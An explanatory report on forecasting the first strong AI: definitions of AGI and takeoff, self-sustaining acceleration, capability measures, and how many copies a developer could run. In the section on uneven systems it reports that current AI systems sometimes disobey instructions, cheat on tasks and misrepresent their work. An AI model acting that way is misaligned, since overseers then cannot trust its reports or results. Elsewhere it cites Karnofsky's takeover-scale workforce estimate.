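# How capable the first strong AI would be and how fast it would grow afterwards

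## What strong AI means and the two questions asked about it

Strong AI is an artificial system with general intelligence at about the human level, able to do roughly the full range of mental work that people do rather than a single job such as translation or chess. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forecasters ask how capable the first such system would be and how quickly its successors would surpass it. The two questions are linked because AI systems already do part of the work of building new ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. A more capable system would presumably do more of the work of building the next one.

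The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out his argument). Forecasters instead care about what a system can do, whether or not it understands anything.

Forecasters use different tests of "human level". The paper Keep the Future Human says that some experts argue AGI is decades away while others argue it already exists. They disagree partly because they have different standards in mind. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that surveys AI experts, asks them when unaided machines will accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy defines AGI as AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and many narrow systems working together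 can qualify. A forecasting question quoted in the LessWrong post *taboo human level intelligence* requires a machine to outscore at least two of three people in a two-hour exam, with questions that the interviewers choose to favour the people. A system could pass that exam and still cost too much to meet the survey's definition.

### Four parts of "how capable"

How capable a system is depends on the breadth of tasks it can do, how well it does each one, how fast it works and how much one copy costs to run. A system will be better at some tasks than others because skills improve at different rates. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that by the time a machine had every human skill, it would be far better than people at some of them, such as arithmetic. It can also be unclear whether a machine has reached human level at a single task. AI Impacts imagines machines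 that replace every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price, and leaves open whether that counts as matching people.

Speed and cost matter just as much. In an invented example, an expert costs $100 an hour, so a forty-hour week of work costs $4,000. Two AI systems can each do everything the expert can, equally well. The slow one works at a quarter of the expert's pace and costs $500 an hour to run, so it does the same work in 160 hours for $80,000. The fast one works at ten times the expert's pace and costs $5 an hour, so it does the work in four hours for $20.

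Someone who saw only the finished work could not tell the two systems apart, and both are human-level by Davidson's definition of AGI. An employer would have little use for the slow one and would run as many copies of the fast one as the supply of chips allowed. Grace thinks a system that matches people at any cost could plausibly come years before one that matches them at a human price, and that people often conflate the two events because they lack separate words for them. AI Impacts adds that the arrival of human-level ability at any price matters for how the public would react and whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly. Effects on the labour market, economic growth and the pace of AI research would come only with the affordable version.

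From here on, "strong AI" refers only to the breadth and level of a system's abilities, not its speed or cost. A forecast of what the first strong AI would do therefore has to specify speed and cost separately.

### Training, running and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the computation used to create a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, and it rises as methods improve.

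Suppose a data centre performs 10 units of computation a day and training a model of a given ability takes 1,000 units, so training occupies the whole data centre for 100 days. If one copy of the finished model uses 0.001 units a day, the data centre can then run 10,000 copies at once. Two years later, better methods have cut the computation needed to train a model of the same ability to 250 units, a fourfold rise in algorithmic efficiency. The developer can now train such a model in 25 days, or use the full 1,000 units to train a more able one. Davidson would count those 1,000 units as 4,000 units of "effective compute", meaning physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software.

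The computation needed to run each copy has not changed so far in the example. If a gain in inference efficiency halved it, the data centre could run 20,000 copies. Chan and colleagues distinguish this from a gain in training efficiency because better training efficiency gives a developer more capable systems from the same hardware, while better inference efficiency lets it run more of them.

Real gains have been large, although their size depends on what is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure is narrow because predicting text is not the same as doing useful work. Estimates collected in the paper for AI methods as a whole range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a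 year.

### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and self-sustaining acceleration

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is measured by how long that period lasts. This is close to the definition that Davidson's report attributes to the book *Superintelligence*, which runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's own takeoff period begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. He concedes that the starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a one-off success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. His period ends about where the *Superintelligence* period begins, so two forecasters could agree on every date and still report different takeoff speeds.

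A takeoff can be slow, but the phrase "intelligence explosion" implies great speed. The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines, and two papers from September 2026 define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

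From here on, this report uses the term in Chan and colleagues' looser sense, which does not require infinite growth. Some equations produce infinite growth, but no laboratory could, because, as Chan and colleagues note, researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The looser sense also covers progress that is finite but fast enough to matter to anyone living through it. It is vague, however, because it does not specify how many years of progress must fit into how many months, and Chan and colleagues admit that there is still no precise test for when an explosion begins.

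Self-sustaining acceleration concerns the source of the speed. Cunningham and colleagues use it for progress that AI systems are sufficient to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Faster progress that a company buys with more researchers or more chips does not qualify. To test for it, one would hold those inputs fixed and watch whether the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency itself rises. Writing A for algorithmic efficiency, the quantity to watch is

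E = d log(dA/dt) / d log A,

the percentage by which the rate of new improvements goes up when the existing level of efficiency is 1% higher. If E is above 1, progress speeds up. If E is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, and if E is below 1, growth fades.

Suppose a company with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips doubles its algorithmic efficiency in twelve months. If the next doubling also takes twelve months, growth is steady, and if it takes eighteen, growth is fading. If it takes six months, the one after that three, and so on, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the halving never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit inside 24 months, which is the mathematical explosion that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

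The acceleration would stop at some point, and its effect depends on when. If methods hit a ceiling after the second doubling, the company has achieved a fourfold improvement in 18 months instead of 24, the kind of burst that Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If the pattern lasts for five doublings, the last three take just over five months in total, instead of three years at the original pace. That is an intelligence explosion in the sense of Chan and colleagues, and it does not require infinite growth. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for any explosion that comes from better software alone. It is not sufficient, because it can stop too early, as in the growth spurt.

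### Two measures of ability

Two measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, recur throughout the debate over how close existing systems are to human level. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains it. For most tasks, METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

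A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

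The main weakness is that the tasks are more self-contained and better specified than most work, and a program can score them. One of the measure's originators, writing for METR (2026), reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI that the real research tasks models can handle are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's staff accept much of this, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. For that update METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the models' designs useful,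 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

So a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that a model could run a research project. The time horizon is more useful for tracking change over several years than for measuring any single model's ability. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

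The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, answers a different difficulty. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, soon become too easy to separate the best ones, and two models have often not taken the same tests. The institute Epoch AI stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates an ability C for every model together with a difficulty D and a slope α for every benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the known scores under the rule

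score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score about 73%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same line even when they have no test in common.

The published index scores are rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI notes that when the index began, a five-point gain coincided with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

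Its weakness is that it reduces a model's abilities to a single number. Ho and colleagues say that one figure cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and in their own data Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A highly specialised model can get a low score while being excellent in its field. This matters for strong AI because a model might be superhuman at mathematics and poor at judging which experiment to run next, and a reader could not tell either from its average score. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon includes speed or price, so the slow and fast systems imagined above would get the same scores on both.

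### Why the starting level matters for later growth

The two systems would have different effects on research. Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 experts at $4,000 a week each and decides to spend another $4 million a week on AI researchers. The slow system costs $80,000 per expert-week of work, so it would add the equivalent of 50 experts, or 5% of the existing workforce. The fast system costs $20 per expert-week, so it would add the equivalent of 200,000, if the company could get enough chips.

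Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate depends heavily on running cost. If each copy cost a thousand times more to run, the low end would fall to about 2,000.

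Running more copies of a system cannot always make up for lower ability. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, a somewhat more capable first system could be worth more than a much cheaper one. Gaps in the range of tasks a system can do could matter even more. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack "taste", a shortage of human labour could hold back progress, and adding computing power to run more copies would then help less and less.

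## Whether the first strong AI would be modest or already above people

Some forecasters expect the first strong AI to resemble a competent employee, able to do the full range of mental work but most of it no better than the people who built it. Others expect that any system able to cover the full range will already be far better than people at most of it.

### Crossing the threshold by a small margin

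One argument for a modest start is that AI improves in small steps. Suppose human level is 100 on some scale of ability and each new generation of systems gains 4 points. The first generation to reach human level would then score less than 104. If each generation gained 40 points, the first to reach human level could score almost 140. The argument holds only if the steps are small and ability can be measured on a single scale where "human level" is one point.

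The history of technology gives some support to the view that AI will advance in small steps. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues that almost all innovations in AI have been tiny advances. Human evolution was probably similar, since no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the essay quotes, worked in AI research for nine years and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. Companies also have a reason to release a system as soon as it shows modest gains, so a half-capable version should be on the market before a fully capable one.

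In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested how a small step might still have a large effect. A system might improve slowly until it could read with real understanding, and then absorb the internet's contents all at once. The essay replies that reading ability comes in degrees. A machine that reads like a ten-year-old would have a predecessor that read like a six-year-old, and its developers would already have given that one the internet to read. Language models have since supported this reply. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of text years before anyone could plausibly claim that they matched people in every area, so the first system to reach that level would not have a large store of unused text to absorb.

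The assumption of a single scale is harder to defend. People have many skills, and a system that has just reached human level in one may have passed it long ago in another. So even if the steps between generations are small, the argument only limits how far the first strong AI exceeds people in the last skill in which it reaches human level.

### A machine that has to be taught

Another reason to expect a modest start is that a mind needs to be taught. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years. That comes to roughly a billion digits, which is also about the most storage he thought a machine would need to carry on a conversation. As a quicker way, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how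 well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing hoped this would go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can think of a fix. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

If he was right about the teaching, the first machine with a human capacity to learn would start out ignorant and stay that way for years. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall drew a similar conclusion in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He noted that people take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, including AI programming. He also expected early software to be incomplete and full of bugs. Since automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI, he predicted that the first human-level systems would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

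Hall's paper is mainly about a different question, whether a learner can reach a level of ability, which he calls "universality", at which it can improve itself without limit. The evidence against universality was that no known mind or program had shown it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. The most promising self-improving programs of the time, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stopped making progress. Another objection was theoretical: a system that learns quickly must start with strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions restrict what it can learn.

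Hall argued that a single researcher can get stuck in a wrong set of assumptions, but a scientific community contains people with many different ones, and over time some of them fit. He saw no upper bound on what science as a whole could learn, so he concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible but would require a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. An average human mind might fall just short. He asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

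Turing had made a similar suggestion, comparing minds to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron sets off others. The reaction dies away if the pile is below a critical size, and grows until it destroys the pile if it is above. He thought that most human minds were "subcritical", so that an idea put to them produced on average less than one idea in reply, while a small proportion were supercritical. A small difference in level could then have a large effect. If each idea leads to 0.9 further ideas on average, one idea eventually yields a total of 10, counting the original. At 0.99 the total is 100, and above 1 it can grow without limit. On this view, a strong AI at an average human level could be useful everywhere and still not start an intelligence explosion.

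Neither man had much evidence for where the critical level lies. Turing said that his analogy was not a convincing argument. Hall took his figure of 140 from the IQ a research scientist supposedly needs, but conceded that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate.

A more basic problem with the argument from education is that a machine's education can be copied. Developers need to educate only one machine, and every copy then knows what it knows. That education could also be quick. Hall himself calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times faster than a person and could finish a college course in ten minutes. At that speed, a twenty-year upbringing would take about a week.

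Today's models also do most of their learning before anyone uses them. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports an estimate by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that a typical large language model (a system such as ChatGPT, which learns to predict text) trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Someone who read four tokens a second without a break would need about 160,000 years to read them all. Turing was right that teaching a machine would be easier than writing out everything it knows, but today's models don't go through a long childhood after they arrive. Hall's prediction about programmers has also failed, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them.

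The argument still has some force where the necessary knowledge is not yet available to copy. Chan and colleagues point out that a system doing AI research can quickly test whether a change works, whereas progress in biology may depend on feedback from the physical world that is slower, noisier and more expensive. A first strong AI could be an expert in everything people have written down and still need new experiments to learn more, as people do.

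### Animal levels first

LeCun has a different reason to expect strong AI to arrive gradually. In a February 2023 post, quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before it reached human level, and that it was nowhere near doing so. He thought a house cat had far more common sense and understanding of the world than any language model. If machines have to pass through the same levels as animals, people will see a cat-level machine, then perhaps a monkey-level one, and the first human-level machine will be only a little above the level before it.

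LeCun has not softened this view as the models have improved. He told an audience at Brown University (2026) that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". Infobae's *El exjefe de IA de Meta lanza una alternativa a ChatGPT* (2026) relays a BBC interview in which he said that current chatbots are not a path even to animal intelligence, because they cannot handle data from the real world. In the same interview, according to DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he said that no robot understands the physical world even as well as a rat. He gave the example of a pen balanced on its tip. A small child knows that the pen will fall and that nobody can tell in which direction, but LeCun thinks a language model would pick one direction, probably the wrong one. His company, AMI Labs, is building systems that learn an abstract model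 of the world and use it to predict the consequences of actions.

In his most recent statement, reported in Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), Yann LeCun says that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. His reasoning rests on a comparison reported in Kiến Thức. A leading model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each come to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes. By this estimate, the child has taken in more data than the model, and almost none of it was text.

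The comparison counts bytes, however, which are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Turing had already noticed that a machine might have no eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. Her case shows that a person can reach human-level intelligence without that stream of visual data, although LeCun could reply that she still had touch and a body, which a language model lacks.

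"Text alone" is also becoming a less accurate description of how developers train their models. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This training goes beyond what people have written, though it still gives the models no experience of the physical world.

The idea of a ladder has held up less well than LeCun's doubts about language models. He accepts that these models are very good at programming, mathematics and producing text, none of which a cat can do. Machines have therefore reached human level in some abilities while remaining below a rat in others. If physical understanding is what they lack, and strong AI requires it, it will be among the last abilities to arrive, and the others will have had years to improve by then. LeCun's observation would then support the opposite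 conclusion, that the first strong AI would be well above people in most respects.

### One mind among thousands

Hall argued in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) that even a machine that fully matched a human researcher would be only one more researcher. He estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to AI, and he assumed that together they improved it at about the pace of Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. His figures imply growth of roughly 60% a year. Divided equally, that comes to 0.002% a year per person, and a single human-level AI working on itself would improve at the same negligible rate.

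Hall concluded that such an AI would do much better working as an accountant and spending its salary on upgrades. It would benefit from everyone else's research for the price of a new computer. It could not expect its own research to catch up later, because its suppliers would be improving too. If it became better at designing chips, so would Intel, and buying would still be cheaper. He thought this held even if the AI put all its resources into self-improvement and the field needed only 1% as many researchers as he had estimated. With 300 researchers, each would contribute 0.2% a year, far below the whole field's 60%.

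The arithmetic is sound for one copy that works at a human pace and has to cover its own costs. But an AI's owner decides what it works on, and the leading AI companies have made automating AI research an explicit goal. Hall granted that an AI running in a laboratory, on equipment it had not paid for, could spend all its time on self-improvement. He dismissed the case because AI laboratories had so few resources, which is no longer true. An AI may also be unable to buy the best upgrades, because companies use their most advanced systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues note.

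The greater difficulty is that nobody would stop at one copy, and many copies of a modest mind can add up to a very large workforce. In an example he called fanciful, Hall supposed that the 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their work, start 30,000 copies of it and resign, leaving their salaries to pay for the computers. Hardware gets cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, and he assumed that software improves about as fast, so the workforce grows at twice the rate that Moore's law alone would give. It multiplies by about 3.3 every year and reaches the equivalent of 5 billion people within a decade. Hall regarded this as an upper limit, since most technologies slow down as they mature and the slowest-improving component holds back the rest.

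A capable AI might also choose not to improve itself because it fears the result. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI able to build a more capable system would have the same reasons to fear that system as people have to fear advanced AI. This applies at any level of ability, so it does not make a modest start more likely. It does suggest that people could not count on a strong AI to improve itself just because it was able to.

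### The weakest skill arrives last

If strong AI means matching people across the full range of mental work, it arrives only when machines acquire the last of the human skills, and their other skills keep improving in the meantime. Katja Grace made an early version of this argument when she pointed out that a machine with every human skill would be far better than people at arithmetic.

On an invented scale, a competent professional scores 100 in each skill and the best person alive scores 130. A hypothetical AI developer's systems start with the scores shown below and improve by a fixed number of points each year.

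| Skill | Score now | Gain per year | Reaches 100 | Score after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 130 | 30 | already | 250 |
| Programming | 110 | 30 | already | 230 |
| Writing | 95 | 15 | in 4 months | 155 |
| Managing long projects | 60 | 20 | in 2 years | 140 |
| Physical common sense | 40 | 15 | in 4 years | 100 |

Strong AI arrives after four years, when physical common sense reaches 100. By then the system is better than the best person alive at the other four skills, and far better in mathematics and programming. The threshold argument still applies to physical common sense. If the developer releases a new system once a year, the first one to qualify will score less than 115 on that skill. But the argument doesn't limit the score in mathematics, which is 250 by then.

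The result depends on the rates of improvement, and the more evenly the skills improve, the more modest the first strong AI will be. Developers who want a general system will work on its weaknesses. If they doubled the gain in physical common sense to 30 points a year, both that skill and project management would reach 100 after two years. Mathematics would then be at 190 and programming at 170, but writing would be at 125, below the best person alive. Some skills may also have a ceiling, because nobody can do better than a correct answer to a simple question.

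How capable the first strong AI would be also depends on the definition. Someone who did not count physical common sense as mental work would, at the original rates, announce strong AI after two years, when that skill was still at 70. The stricter the definition, the later and more capable the first strong AI would be. People who disagree about how capable it would be may just have different lists of skills in mind.

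An AI far above people in some skills may be less useful than its scores suggest, since many jobs need several skills at once. Its lead also depends on which people it is compared with. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that people with narrow software tools already achieve more than Einstein could with pencil and paper. If unaided human intelligence is 1 and a human-level AI that can build smarter AI is 2, existing tools raise people to 1.1, then 1.2, and so on. By the time the first strong AI arrived, the people around it would have years of experience with earlier systems that were already superhuman at mathematics or programming. Its lead over a well-equipped research team could therefore be small, even though it would be far more capable than an unaided person.

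AI safety researchers expected AI's abilities to be uneven well before the systems of 2026. When GPT-4 was among the leading models, seventeen of them gave interviews about what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven thought it would roughly be a larger language model with some modifications, while four expected something quite different. Richard Ngo reasoned that models do best on short tasks and get steadily worse on longer ones, so by the time one could work alone for a month, it would already have published theoretical physics papers. Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Daniel Filan recalled that a few years earlier, when everyone was excited about the Go-playing program AlphaGo, many people had expected general intelligence to look like it, and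 he cautioned that expecting it to look like a language model might be the same mistake.

### How wide the human range is

Unevenness aside, a system might pass quickly from the ability of a dull person to that of a brilliant one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the range of possible brain designs, and that people notice it because they spend their lives among other people. If he is right, an AI improving at a steady rate would seem stupid for a long time, then pass through the whole human range between one generation of AI and the next.

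Biology offers some support. Hall points out that humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet humans have spread across the planet while chimpanzees are endangered. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than modern humans do, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans reaching Europe. Hall infers that some small change in the brain produced a general ability to learn. The writer Scott Alexander similarly points out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but it then took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons.

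The Center on Long-Term Risk essay accepts that small changes in a brain can have huge effects, but disputes the timing. For most of those twenty million years, natural selection was not working mainly on intelligence. The brains of human ancestors grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's before language, cooking or agriculture. Most of what separates modern people from their ancestors came later, through culture, which accumulates slowly. A chimpanzee and Einstein may therefore differ by a few changes to the brain and several thousand years of other people's discoveries.

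Games allow a more direct test, because their human players range from weak to strong. In chess, the program Mac Hack VI played in tournaments in 1967 at about the level of a modest club player, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, a program written by Albert Zobrist in 1968 could beat a complete beginner, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Machines thus took about thirty years to cross most of the human range in chess and nearly fifty in Go, and neither crossing looks like a jump from one generation of programs to the next.

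AI can cross the human range much faster when developers make a serious effort with modern methods. The essay recounts that in 2015 DeepMind's general game-playing program was still worse than people at the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and by 2017 Microsoft researchers had beaten the game with a system built for it. Chan and colleagues report that in AI research, the best systems could do only seconds-long tasks in 2023, but by 2026 could do tasks that take human experts hours to days. This shows that a range which took decades to cross in chess might now take a few years, although the improvement in AI research is not a crossing from the worst researcher to the best.

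How capable the first strong AI would be depends on how long machines take to cross the human range compared with the interval between new systems. If the crossing takes thirty years and a new system appears every year, each covers about 3% of the range, and the first to match a weak performer will itself be weak. If the crossing takes two years and a new system appears every six months, each covers a quarter of the range. A system could skip the range altogether only if the crossing took no longer than one interval. The crossings in chess and Go took far longer than that. Progress in AI research has been fast, but it has still taken several generations of models to get from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take them days.

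### Uneven systems and the dispute over AGI

The systems of 2026 are about as uneven as the weakest-skill argument implies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. In March, no leading model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Astra at 62.7% in its standard set-up and at 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. Yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

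Reliability is uneven too. METR publishes time horizons for an 80% success rate as well as for 50%, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the task must be a quarter as long, or one hour. For 90% it must be about 27 minutes, and for 99% less than two and a half. A project of ten one-hour tasks that must all succeed would then succeed only about 11% of the time, unless someone caught and corrected the failures.

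GPT-5 failed some of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt, so trying again would not have helped with those. Trying again could help with tasks that a model fails at random, if it can tell when it has failed. An employer who wanted to replace a person with such a model would need to know which tasks it fails every time and which it fails at random.

These mixed results explain much of the dispute over whether AGI already exists. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and some news outlets declared that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was making no such claim, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, rejected the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that ChatGPT surpasses people at many tasks, according to Infobae. LeCun told students in Paris in September that language models are not a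 viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. Altman and LeCun could both be right about the facts, because a system can surpass people at many tasks and still lack an ability that every person has.

Under the definition used here, Astra's debugging failures count against calling it a strong AI, because debugging is ordinary professional work in the field where AI companies have the most expertise and data. If a successor overcomes these failures, it will presumably keep Astra's ability in mathematics, so the first system to pass a strict test would start out far above most people in at least that subject. A forecaster with a looser test could say that the first strong AI has already arrived and that it was modest, since it needed help with debugging.

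## Speed, number of copies and running cost

Even if the first strong AI were no better at any task than one competent researcher, it could have a large effect within weeks, because its owner could copy it, run each copy faster than a person works and keep all the copies running day and night. A person with an ordinary job works 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A copy that works at the same pace without stopping does the work of about four people, and one that works ten times as fast does the work of 42. A thousand of the faster copies would do as much work as 42,000 researchers.

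OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest daily users at the company already have its coding agent, Codex, do many hours of work in a single day. By May 2026, 70.2% of individual users had made a request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than an hour.

Forecasts often combine number and speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the forecast AI 2027, as described in The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality*, one system does the work of 50,000 coders at 30 times their speed, which equals the work of 1.5 million coders.

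More copies can make up for lower speed only when the work can be divided among them. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a person needs a day for each step. A thousand copies at human speed would still need 1,000 days, while one copy at 100 times human speed would need ten. Even a fast copy may have to wait because, as Amodei notes, the physical world or the software it is using may be slow to respond.

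### Hardware left over from training

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the developer of the first strong AI would probably have enough hardware to run many copies at once. This surplus is called a hardware overhang.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of the first strong AI its developer could run. He assumed that training would take 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

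The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If C is the training compute, T the length of training in seconds and f the computation that one copy uses per second, the training hardware can run

N = C / (T × f)

copies. With Karnofsky's figures and a year of training, N is about 300 million. A developer that finished the same training in three months must have had four times as many chips, and could run about 1.3 billion.

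Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. The training run he assumed is far larger than any that developers had carried out by 2025. Figures given by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* imply that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If a model trained with that much compute were a strong AI and needed 10^14 FLOP per second to run, the same amount of compute could run only about 60,000 copies for a year.

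The claim about hundreds of millions of copies depends on strong AI needing vastly more computing power to train than to run. If training turns out to need little computing power, the chips used for it will be able to run fewer copies. The developer would still have its other chips, however, and Karnofsky points out that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently.

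### Counting researchers in tokens

A more direct method is to look at the chips a company already has and ask how much work they could do. Chan and colleagues reached their figure of at least millions of researchers in this way, dividing the number of tokens that a developer can generate in a day by the number that correspond to one researcher's working day. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

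10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so they give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first started from hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. That gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started from usage. ChatGPT sent perhaps 4 billion messages a day at about 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' use of the models added about a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. The two results are fairly close, and the paper settled on 19 trillion.

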